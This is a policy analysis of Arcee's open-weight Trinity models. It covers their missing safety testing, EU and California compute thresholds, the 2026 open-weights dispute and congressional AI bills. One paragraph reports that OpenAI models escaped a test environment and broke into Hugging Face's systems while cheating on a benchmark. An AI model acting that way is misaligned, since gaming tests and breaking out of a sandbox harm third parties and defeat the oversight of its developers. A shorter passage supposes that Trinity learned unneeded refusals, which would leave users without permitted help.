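Arcee has published much more about how it trained Trinity than about how people might misuse it. In the main text of the technical report, Sirovatka and colleagues test the models' abilities and speed, but they describe no tests of whether the models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, no training to refuse dangerous requests, and no policy for deciding whether a model is safe to release. The model cards for Trinity-Large-Preview and Trinity-Large-Thinking have no safety section or misuse warning. Arcee may have run such tests privately or described them elsewhere, but users would normally look for them in the technical report and model cards.

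Trinity may still refuse some requests. Sirovatka and colleagues made part of its instruction data with "stronger teacher models", which probably refused some requests, and Trinity could have learned to do the same. The team also used a learned reward model to score answers that a program couldn't check, and that model may have given refusals higher scores. Testing would be needed to find out how often Trinity refuses and how easily a user can prompt it to comply anyway.

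The clearest warning is on the model card for Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, a snapshot from partway through pretraining. The card lists "Not aligned for safety, helpfulness, or conversational tone" as a known limitation. Arcee left the model unaligned on purpose, and it is awkward to misuse because adapting it takes a lot of computing power and expertise. Most attackers would find Trinity-Large-Thinking more useful, because Arcee has already trained it to use tools and do long tasks.

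Arcee's best defence is that attackers can already download stronger models from Z.ai or Moonshot, so withholding Trinity would barely reduce the danger. This argument is reasonable while Trinity trails its rivals, but it weakens as Arcee catches up. McQuade told Mint that he wants the United States to "catch up to and surpass China", and a model that surpassed China's would give attackers capabilities they couldn't already get.

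GS1 may reach that point sooner in science, where current open models are weak. The planned controls on GS1's tools would not stop someone who downloaded the weights and ran them with other software. The joint announcement does not mention testing the weights for dangerous uses before release. The Energy Department's laboratories employ scientists who could do such tests, so Arcee could arrange them more easily for GS1 than it could for Trinity.

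### Where Trinity falls under existing law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers "frontier" models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The table uses the earlier six-FLOP estimates for pretraining:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of EU threshold | Share of California threshold |
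|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 13% | 1.3% |
| Assumed trillion-parameter model, 32 billion active | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 48% | 4.8% |
| The same with 104 billion active, as in Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 156% | 16% |

Trinity Large is far below both thresholds. Arcee's next model would probably be below both too, but it could come close to the EU threshold. The EU counts all the computation used for training, including post-training, and the European Commission's guidance also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data. If Arcee used as much computation for post-training as for pretraining, the total for the assumed model would be 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating synthetic data could then put it over the EU threshold. California also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the assumed model would still be at about a tenth of California's threshold.

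The Act's exemption for open models ends at the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so crossing it would matter to Arcee. Below the threshold, a developer that publishes its model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence can skip most of the required technical documentation. It must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. These duties probably apply to Arcee, since Europeans can download Trinity. Above the threshold, even an open developer has to test its model for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. However, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as one that does.

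SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. A developer above the law's threshold must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. If the developer also has annual revenue above $500 million, it must publish and follow a safety framework.

### Whether compute measures danger

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, from the model's size and the amount of data, and can't lower it by making the model do badly on a test. The thresholds also spare most small companies the cost of compliance.

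But compute is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. Trinity Large's pretraining used about an eighth of the EU threshold because of its sparse design. Without that design, it would have taken about 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the threshold. The sparse model is presumably less capable than one that used every parameter, but surely not 31 times less capable.

Post-training has a similar effect. Two months of it almost quadrupled Trinity's score on the AIME25 mathematics test. If the chips ran at 10% of their peak speed, as they did in pretraining, this raised total training compute to only about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

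Distillation also lets a developer benefit from the computation that went into someone else's model, and a threshold based on the student model's training misses most of that computation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 post on the company's website that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch and brings Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. Trinity also learned some of its behaviour from stronger teacher models, which Sirovatka and colleagues don't name.

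A model's danger also depends on its training data. A small model trained on virology could be more dangerous than a huge one trained on novels. Scientific data and practice at running experiments, for example, could make GS1 much more capable in some fields without adding much to its training compute. Compute is a reasonable way to decide which models to test first, but a poor substitute for testing them.

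### The dispute over open models in 2026

The argument became public in July 2026, after Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 unsettled American AI companies. The Trump administration weighed sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Reports suggested that some officials also wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open models.

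On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Arcee and its investor Emergence Capital both signed. Many signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original 25 sold access to a closed frontier model of their own, although Microsoft resells OpenAI's. But Google and OpenAI signed within days, so self-interest does not fully explain the letter's support.

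The signatories' best argument is that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. An incident that month gave them a strong example. Models from OpenAI, a closed developer, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Hugging Face said it had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. Closed developers could partly solve this by giving vetted defenders less restricted versions, but a company under attack may not have time to apply.

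Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities a "public good" and thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would not reduce misuse, since attackers are rarely legitimate American businesses. He disagreed with the letter over whether wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

His strongest example was biology. Software companies can sometimes fix a newly discovered flaw within days. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when things go well. Giving everyone the same model would therefore help the attacker first. The Effective Altruism Forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* quotes Anthropic as saying it could not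 rule out that one of its models would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Arcee has published nothing showing how close Trinity is to that level.

Both sides oppose a blanket ban and want targeted measures against unlawful copying of closed models, but they disagree about when to act. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei has the better argument here. Waiting for a demonstrated harm makes sense when the maker can recall the product, but the signatories themselves admit that developers can't control weights after release. Amodei's proposal would exempt less capable models, including those from startups, so it might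 not cover Trinity.

By autumn there was some evidence that criminals were using open models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models and with illicitly resold access to other models. The use of resold access partly supports Nvidia's reply to its critics, quoted by Axios, that the risks of misuse are "not unique to open systems". The agency also found that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. These findings don't ease the worry about biological misuse, because defenders have no equivalent of a software update against it.

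### The bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

The FRONTIER Act would probably affect Arcee least. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act, which defined large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, ArcaMax reported.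 Arcee's last published revenue was $2 million. Even the $430 million in annual sales that might satisfy its Series B investors in five years would be below that threshold.

The July bill would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, as Policy Gradients explained. Trahan's revised version and the other two proposals would leave stronger state laws in place. Small companies usually prefer a single national rule because they can't afford to follow many different ones. This matters for Arcee only if states start to regulate models much smaller than those California covers.

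Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Its effect on Arcee depends mostly on which models count as advanced. A closed developer waiting for approval might test its model with a few customers, but Arcee can't release weights to the public gradually. A two-month wait would be a third of the time Z.ai took to get from GLM-5 to GLM-5.3. But approval is only useful for open weights if it comes before release, because an order to suspend Trinity would leave every downloaded copy working, whereas a closed model can be shut off for everyone. Arcee would have the same problem with the "kill switch" that some lawmakers proposed after the attack on Hugging Face.

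The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, could be the most expensive for Arcee. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a company retrained Trinity and connected it to its own software, and the resulting agent mistakenly deleted another firm's records, Arcee could be liable even though it could not have seen how the agent was set up or stopped the deletion. Trinity's licence disclaims any warranty, but the firm that lost its records would never have accepted that licence. A $50 million judgment would equal a third of the reported Series B. Congress could prevent this by moving liability to whoever modified or deployed the model, or by exempting small developers. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so they would probably not affect the release of GS1.

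For now, Arcee can release models of Trinity's size without the audits and safety frameworks that lawmakers want from its largest rivals. That saves the 30-person company money, but customers such as banks and hospitals may still want to know how Trinity behaves when someone tries to misuse it. They would have to run the tests themselves or rely on Arcee's. Assuming outside tests for cyber and biological misuse cost $1 million per model, Arcee could pay to test one with less than 1% of the Series B money.
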